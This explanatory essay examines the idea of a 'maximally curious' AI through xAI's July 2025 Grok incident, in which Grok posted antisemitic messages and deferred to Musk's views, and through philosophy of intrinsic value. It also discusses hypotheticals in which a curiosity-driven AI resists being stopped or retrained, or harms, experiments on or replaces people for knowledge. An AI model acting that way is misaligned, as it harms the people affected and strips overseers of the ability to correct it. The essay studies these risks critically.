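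In early July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, according to PolitiFact. Late on 7 July, a software update also mistakenly restored some old instructions. Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that an outdated instruction had led Grok to mirror the tone and context of users' posts, even extremist ones.

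xAI apologized and said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Musk's own explanations varied. On 9 July he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Three days later, in a post quoted by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The software developer Simon Willison noticed that one of the instructions xAI blamed did not appear in the history of its published prompts.

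These explanations could all be partly right. An instruction to match the tone of a conversation produces extremist posts only if the model can write them and has no stronger tendency to refuse. But it matters whether the fault lay in the instruction or in what the model had learned, because xAI could delete an instruction in minutes but would need to train the model further to change what it had learned.

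Grok 4, released on 9 July, had a different problem. Musk had billed it as "maximally truth-seeking", but when users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. In a statement that Willison quotes, xAI explained that the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for the company's or Musk's views to align itself with. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI considered this wrong for a truth-seeking AI and told Grok to rely on its own "independent analysis".

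The New York Times later asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its prompt. According to The Decoder, the changes moved its answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, and a business version without those prompts gave more neutral answers. What Grok presented as true therefore depended partly on a few sentences that xAI could quickly edit.

This shows that a company can announce an aim, write it into an AI's instructions and still get conduct that contradicts it. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if xAI trained an AI to be curious. An instruction to seek the truth is not a final goal, and we can explain Grok's posts, which copied the tone of their surroundings, without supposing that it had a hidden goal.

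The episode doesn't confirm Musk's fear of morality inversion either, though an AI that praises Hitler after its makers tried to teach it good conduct is just what he had warned about. xAI attributed Grok's posts to badly chosen instructions, not to a reversal of its values. In 2023 Alexander tested Musk's fear on ChatGPT by asking it to say good things about a series of historical figures, ending with Hitler. ChatGPT refused the last request, and he concluded that its training had worked. Alexander adds that curiosity would not prevent inversion anyway, because a curious AI whose values were reversed might dislike interesting things so much that it replaced Earth's cities with moon dust.

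### Telling it to stop

xAI ended the episode by taking Grok offline and rewriting its instructions, and Grok did nothing to prevent this. Alexander's last argument against a maximally curious AI is that it might not be so easy to correct. If Musk builds an AI that follows his orders, he can order it to be maximally curious. If it then starts vivisecting people, he can say "Stop!" and it will. If he makes curiosity its final goal from the beginning, it has no reason to obey, since stopping would mean learning less. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from retraining it, just as the AI that wants titanium cubes refuses to become one that wants happiness.

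The same difference affects whether people could get the AI's help. One common plan is to build an AI slightly smarter than humans and ask it to work out how to control superintelligence. An obedient AI would work on the problem, but a curious one might prefer to study insects, or might find it just as interesting to work out how to ensure that future AIs are never safe.

This argument assumes that developers can train an AI to obey, which is difficult for the same reason as training it to be curious. An AI rewarded for following orders might come to want its users' approval instead, and stop obeying once it could get approval another way. Developers have far more experience training AIs to obey, and they can observe many failures while the AIs are still weak. But Grok's trouble in July 2025 arose partly because it complied too readily.

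An obedient AI also gives great power to whoever gives it orders, and Alexander appreciates that Musk doesn't want to be a dictator. But for now Alexander would prefer a world in which many people have AIs that follow their orders, with governments keeping the peace roughly as they do today. People could decide later, with the help of much better advisers, whether any single goal was safe enough to make permanent.

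If maximal curiosity turned out to be a mistake, people who had only ordered an AI to be curious could withdraw the order. They could do nothing about the mistake if they had made curiosity the AI's final goal. Withdrawing the order wouldn't undo what the AI had already done, and if Musk is right that humans will eventually lose control of superintelligence, orders will one day stop working.

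## Is knowledge or complexity good in itself, and is it good enough alone?

Suppose xAI solved every training problem and built an AI that wanted knowledge above all else, and the AI acquired an enormous amount of it. Whether this would be a success depends on what knowledge is worth. Many philosophers have held that knowledge is good in itself, and some have held something similar about complexity or order, but few of them thought either was enough alone.

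### Why knowledge might be good in itself

The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) thought that four things were intrinsically good, meaning good in themselves and not only for what they lead to: virtue, knowledge, pleasure and justice (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *William David Ross*, 2010). By justice he meant happiness in proportion to virtue. He treated the moral convictions of thoughtful people as data, as a scientist treats observations, and didn't derive the list from a deeper principle. He thought we should give up a conviction only if it conflicts with others that survive reflection better.

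We can test the idea that knowledge is good in itself by imagining two worlds whose inhabitants are equally virtuous and happy. In one they understand physics, history and each other, while in the other they have false beliefs about all three. Most people would probably call the first world better. If so, they value knowledge for more than the virtue or pleasure it brings.

A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good, can reply that people make this judgement out of habit, because knowledge is so often useful that they still approve of it even in an imaginary case where it makes nobody happier. But Nozick's experience machine, described in Thomas Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014), makes this reply harder to accept. The machine stimulates the brain to give someone the illusion, and therefore the pleasure, of doing anything they like. A hedonist should think a life on the machine is ideal,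 but most people don't want that life.

Someone who thinks the good is whatever people want can accept that knowledge is good for those who want it and still deny that it is good in itself. In Hurka's example, Freud refused painkillers at the end of his life so that he could think clearly. On this view, clear thinking was good for Freud because he preferred it. A superintelligence that wanted knowledge would presumably benefit from getting it, but a paperclip maximizer would benefit just as much from paperclips.

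Hurka suggests that knowledge, like achievement, is valuable because it involves a match between mind and world. When you know something, your mind matches the world, and when you achieve something, the world comes to match a goal you had in mind. Someone in the experience machine lacks both kinds of match. Many writers, he says, give the highest value to knowledge that covers many times, places and objects and explains other things a person knows, as a physical law explains many observations. Ross also valued general principles above isolated facts. An AI with this standard would have little reason to memorize isolated facts, such as the numbers in a phone book.

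Cruel research can also meet the standard. An AI that discovered the general laws of how people break under torture would know something true that explained a great deal. Hurka raises a similar problem for theories that base value on rationality, since a person who carries out a complex plan to hurt many people may exercise as much rationality as someone who helps them. Ross could condemn the torture because he thought the duty not to harm people was stronger than the duty to produce good, but an AI that had only his belief in the value of knowledge would lack that duty.

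Ross's ranking of the four goods also supports a knowledge maximizer less than it seems to. He put virtue far above everything else, knowledge next and pleasure last. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he considered knowledge better than pleasure only when it at least partly fulfils a desire to know, because he regarded that desire as virtuous.

### Nozick on diversity and order

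In 1981 Nozick proposed that one property, which he called organic unity, explains most of what people value. Something has organic unity to the extent that it brings diverse parts together into a whole. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) reconstructs his argument as an inference to the best explanation:

1. People rank paintings, scientific theories and living things by value.
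2. They tend to prefer paintings that unify varied material, theories that explain varied data (Newton's over Kepler's, for example), and complex organisms over simple ones (humans over worms).
3. Degrees of organic unity explain these rankings better than anything else does.
4. So organic unity is probably what makes these things valuable.

Nozick's organic unity is more promising than most measures of complexity because it requires both unity and diversity, which rules out noise, which has no unity, and crystals, which don't have much diversity. But Nozick never defined organic unity precisely, and he thought it took different forms in art, biology and human life. A designer who wanted an AI to maximize it would have to write a formula for it, and would then face the same trouble as with other measures of complexity.

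Philosophical Disquisitions objects that the evidence for the rankings is thin, because Nozick cites writers who support him but doesn't survey the relevant fields or engage with contrary views. The blog also rejects using organic unity to rank human lives. People probably differ in how well they unify diverse elements, but few would conclude that some lives are worth more than others.

Pain is a more serious problem for the theory. Hurka asks whether someone in pain can still have organic unity, and it seems they can. An AI that cared only about organic unity would then have no direct reason to relieve the pain. Nozick can avoid this objection because he allowed that other things, such as pleasure, might also be valuable.

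Hurka also points out that joining two organic unities into a larger one creates more unity, and therefore more value. An AI that maximized organic unity might want to merge everyone in a city into a single mind with millions of specialized parts. It could argue that this mind was as far above a person as a person is above a worm, and Nozick's account would make that hard to deny.

### Floridi's case for information

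The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes further than Ross or Nozick. He thinks everything that exists has at least a little intrinsic value. He considers being, which he understands as information, more fundamental than life and pain.

Floridi's argument in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* begins with a woman called Mary. Kant held that people deserve respect because they are rational. But if Mary permanently lost her reason, most people would think she still deserved some respect, so that respect must rest on something else, perhaps on her being a living creature that can feel. If she then died, her corpse would still deserve some respect, as Hector's did in the *Iliad* when Achilles abused it. A corpse isn't alive, so Floridi looks for a more general property and arrives at being an information object.

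An information object is a bundle of data and rules for how the object behaves. Floridi's example is a pawn in chess. If you lose one, you can replace it with a cork and keep playing, because a piece's colour, position and possible moves make it a pawn.

Floridi uses "information entropy" to mean the destruction, pollution or depletion of information objects, which is different from both Shannon's entropy and thermodynamic entropy. Under his four laws, we should not cause information entropy, should prevent it, should remove it, and should protect and enrich the infosphere, the whole system of information objects. In *Entropy as Evil in Information Ethics*, Floridi and Sanders similarly define evil actions as those that increase entropy.

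Floridi isolates the value of information by imagining two worlds that are identical except that one has lost a unique database. He thinks the world that still has it is very slightly better, just because it is richer.

Philip Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, replies that a thing can deserve respect without having intrinsic value. Damaging a stranger's love letters is wrong because the stranger cares about them. The same may be true of Hector's body, which his father Priam badly wanted back. Brey also thinks Floridi generalizes too quickly. Even if rocks, animals and works of art all had intrinsic value, they might have it for different reasons, and it wouldn't follow that everything else has it.

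Brey objects that, under Floridi's information ethics, a human being and a vat of toxic waste are equally valuable as information objects. Floridi can answer that humans also have other kinds of value, and he does give human dignity absolute respect. But as Brey points out, that extra value then comes from outside the theory. This matters less if people use information ethics alongside other moral theories, as Floridi intends, but it would be a serious problem for an AI guided by information ethics alone.

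Such an AI might notice Floridi's remark that a world in which nothing ever changed would contain no evil, and decide to freeze everything. His fourth law counts against this because it requires enrichment, but the AI would then need some way to weigh enrichment against safety. Floridi also thinks it silly to call destroying an old copy of a database a moral crime. The AI could infer that copies make destruction less serious, and so that killing a person is less serious if they have been scanned.

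### Can something be good if it matters to nobody?

In *A critique of information ethics*, Doyle (2010) argues that Floridi fails to show that morality should concern anything beyond beings that can suffer or have preferences. This objection rests on the common view that nothing is good unless it matters to someone.

The claim that a good thing must matter to someone can mean that someone has to experience it, or only that someone has to care about it. In Hurka's example, a man's colleagues ridicule him behind his back, but he believes they respect him and is pleased about it. Their ridicule never affects his experience, but it still matters to him in the broader sense because he wants their respect and doesn't have it.

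The usual counterexample is the last human alive, who can set off a bomb that would destroy all remaining life. Hurka says many people will think this person has a strong duty not to, even though no human would be left to care. But some of the animals can feel pleasure and pain, so things still matter to them. A fairer test would leave only mosses and libraries. Some people would still think it wrong to blow those up, but the intuition is weaker, and it may partly be a judgement about the kind of person who would want to. Hurka adds only that the idea of value in a world without minds isn't self-contradictory, so a definition can't settle the matter.

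If a good has to matter to someone, complexity without conscious beings is worthless. It is less clear whether a superintelligence's knowledge would have value. Ross thought of knowledge as a state of mind, and nobody can be sure that a superintelligence would have experiences. If it had none, its discoveries might be worth no more than a library that nobody will ever read.

Even conscious experience might not be enough to make discoveries valuable. Hurka attributes to John Stuart Mill the view that reading poetry adds nothing to a life unless the reader enjoys it, and that the most valuable things combine such an activity with enjoyment of it. On this view, a superintelligence that was conscious but took no pleasure in its discoveries would create little of value by making them.

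Anyone unsure which of these views is right has a good reason to favour conscious beings who are learning and enjoying it. Such beings have some value on nearly every view, whereas an archive that matters to nobody has value on only a few.

### People and totals

Suppose, despite these doubts, that knowledge is good whoever has it. An AI that maximizes it still needs a rule for combining the knowledge of different minds, and the simplest rule is to add it up. If ten people know 10 units each, the total is 100. If the AI can use the same resources to build one machine that knows 1,000 units, replacing the people with the machine makes the total ten times as high. If the total is the moral standard, this exchange is an improvement, whether or not a curious AI would find it worthwhile.

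Total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of happiness, faces the same complaint. It seems to allow us to replace people with happier ones, as if people mattered only as containers for happiness. Hurka surveys this and other ways of combining the value in different lives, and each has implications that are hard to accept. The last column of the table applies these methods to knowledge.

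| How to combine lives | Troubling result for human lives | Troubling result for knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add them up | A vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, flourishing one | One machine can be worth more than all of humanity |
| Take the average | Killing people who are below average can be an improvement | Killing people who know less than average can be an improvement |
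| Count only the best | Everyone else should serve the most excellent few, as Nietzsche thought | Everyone else should serve the superintelligence |

Maximizing knowledge is worse than maximizing happiness in at least one respect, because it gives suffering no weight. A total utilitarian would accept an experiment that hurts its subjects only if it produced enough happiness to outweigh their pain. Someone who values only knowledge would not require this, and a careful record of the pain may even add to the knowledge they want to maximize.

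Knowledge is also easier to copy than happiness. If total knowledge counts each fact once, your death wouldn't lower the total as long as an AI had learned everything you know. If it counts a fact again for every mind that knows it, the AI could raise the total by filling the universe with identical minds that have memorized the same encyclopedia. A designer could avoid both results by counting how much each person understands about their own life and world, but then it matters who has the knowledge, and the goal is no longer just a sum.

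A right, by contrast, limits how someone may pursue a total. Ross believed that people have claims not to be used as means to other people's pleasure, but that a large enough gain in pleasure, or in good generally, could override these claims. A superintelligence planning an experiment might expect an extremely large gain in knowledge. To protect people from such an AI, their rights would have to be much harder to override than Ross thought.

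Rights have to restrict what the AI itself may do. Adding "few rights violations" to the list of things to maximize also wouldn't protect people's rights, because the AI would then torture one person whenever this prevented two others from being tortured. Philosophers disagree about how it can be wrong to harm one person if doing so would prevent the same harm to two, a well-known puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. But someone who fears that a superintelligence will use people as experimental subjects has a practical reason to want such restrictions.

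Requiring consent would still allow some research, since people volunteer for medical trials and many would probably volunteer to be studied by a superintelligence. But the consent would have to be informed, and an AI far more intelligent than its volunteers might be able to persuade them to agree to almost anything. Rights and consent also do little to prevent humanity's slow replacement. If the AI persuaded people to have fewer children and gradually built machines in their place, it might never violate anyone's rights. Anyone who objected to this future would need a reason beyond rights and consent to want humanity to continue.

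### Curiosity as one goal among several

Most of these problems arise because knowledge or complexity is the AI's only goal. Scott Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten that understanding the universe would be a very admirable goal for an AI, but can't be the whole strategy for making it safe.

Musk has sometimes named more than one goal. According to AIgazine, which relied on a post from the account X Freeze, he argued that an AI that values truth, curiosity and beauty is more likely to stay aligned with human interests. In AIgazine's account, truth keeps the AI in touch with reality, curiosity leads it to try to understand humanity, and beauty connects it to the best parts of the world. The post didn't explain how to build such an AI or what it should do when the three values conflict.

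An AI that also loved beauty might keep the forests of a planet it had completely explored, because they would still be beautiful. Whether it did would depend on what it considered beautiful. By Schmidhuber's definition, the most beautiful data take the fewest bits to describe, so a blank screen would count as very beautiful. An AI that shared human taste might preserve Venice but place little value on the people who live in its ugly suburbs. None of Musk's three values is directly about whether anyone is happy or free.

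OMNI, a 2023 framework, uses a language model to judge what is worth learning, so its curiosity reflects what people find interesting. But people are interested in many things they would hate to live through, such as murders, shipwrecks and the fall of Rome. A model that learned from their writing might reasonably predict that a civil war would interest them more than a quiet village. An AI that used this model to decide what to study would read a lot of history, but if it used the model to decide what to create, it might start a civil war.

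Schmidhuber's own design has an external reward as well as the intrinsic one, and the external reward could in principle measure human welfare. How well the AI then looked after people would depend on how its designers combined the two rewards.

### Weights, minimums and caps

Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between human welfare and knowledge. Its designers think welfare is much more important, so they give it a weight of 0.9 and give knowledge only 0.1. If welfare receives x units, the AI's score is

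0.9 · (1 − e^(−x)) + 0.1 · p · (100 − x),

where p is the amount of knowledge that one unit of resources produces, and starts at 1. Welfare has diminishing returns, because people need food and medicine much more than they need a third house. Knowledge grows linearly, because there is always more to learn.

At first, resources add 0.9 per unit to the score if they go to welfare and 0.1 if they go to knowledge, so the AI begins with welfare. After x units, the rate for welfare has fallen to 0.9 · e^(−x). The AI switches to knowledge when this rate reaches 0.1, which happens when e^(−x) = 1/9, so x = ln 9, or about 2.2 units. Welfare is then at 1 − 1/9, or 89% of its maximum, and the other 97.8 units go to knowledge.

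People get most of the welfare they could have had while using about 2% of the resources, but the formula doesn't specify how the AI should distribute that welfare. Everyone might live at 89% of the maximum, or one person in nine might get nothing while the rest get the maximum.

The balance between welfare and knowledge also depends on p, the productivity of the AI's research. Each unit spent on knowledge adds 0.1 · p to the score, so as p rises, welfare falls to 1 − p/9 of its maximum. This is 67% at p = 3 and zero at p = 9. At p = 20, each unit spent on knowledge adds 2 to the score, which is more than a unit spent on welfare can ever add, so welfare receives nothing even though the designers still give it a weight of 0.9.

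Hurka explains that we can't strictly say one good is worth twice as much as another, because the ratio depends on the units we choose for each. Making the AI 20 times more productive at generating knowledge has the same effect on its choice as measuring knowledge in units one-twentieth the size. We can therefore infer very little from a weight of 0.9 about how well the AI will treat people unless we also know the units and how productive the AI will become.

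The designers could change the rule in several ways. The table shows how many units welfare receives under each rule, with its share of the maximum in brackets.

| Rule | p = 1 | p = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 2.2 (89%) | 0 (0%) |
| Weighted sum, but welfare gets at least 5 units | 5 (99%) | 5 (99%) |
| Weighted sum, but knowledge beyond 50 units doesn't count | 50 (almost 100%) | 97.5 (almost 100%) |
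| Welfare multiplied by knowledge | 4.6 (99%) | 4.6 (99%) |

The guaranteed minimum protects people however productive research becomes, and it uses only 5% of the resources. But the AI has no reason to give more than the minimum, so if the population doubled, twice as many people would share the same 5 units. The designers could guarantee a level of welfare instead, but then the AI would look for whatever counted as welfare and used the fewest resources. It might keep a few people sedated and contented. Like Bostrom's AI with its 32 paperclips, it might also never stop checking that it had met the guarantee.

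With a cap on knowledge, better research is good for people, because the AI reaches the cap sooner and has more left over for them. But this works only if the designers set the cap low enough for the AI to reach. At p = 20, the AI can produce at most 2,000 units of knowledge, so with a cap of 5,000, welfare would still get nothing. A cap low enough to be safe may also give up most of the knowledge that made the goal attractive.

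Multiplying the two goods comes closer to Mill's idea that they are worth most in combination. An AI that gives people nothing scores zero, however much knowledge it gains. If research becomes 20 times more productive, every division of the resources scores 20 times as high, so the best division stays the same. But this rule also treats people's happiness as worthless if nobody knows anything, which is too harsh. Mill also wanted the same person to have both the pleasure and the activity, whereas this AI could keep all the knowledge for itself and give people only the pleasure.

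These rules all cover how much welfare people have, not what the AI may do to them. An AI could give everyone 99% of the possible welfare and still read their thoughts, choose their partners and arrange their quarrels to see what happened. If people enjoyed their lives and never found out, the AI would score no worse under any rule in the table. To prevent this, the designers would have to restrict how the AI gets its knowledge as well as how many resources it uses to get it.
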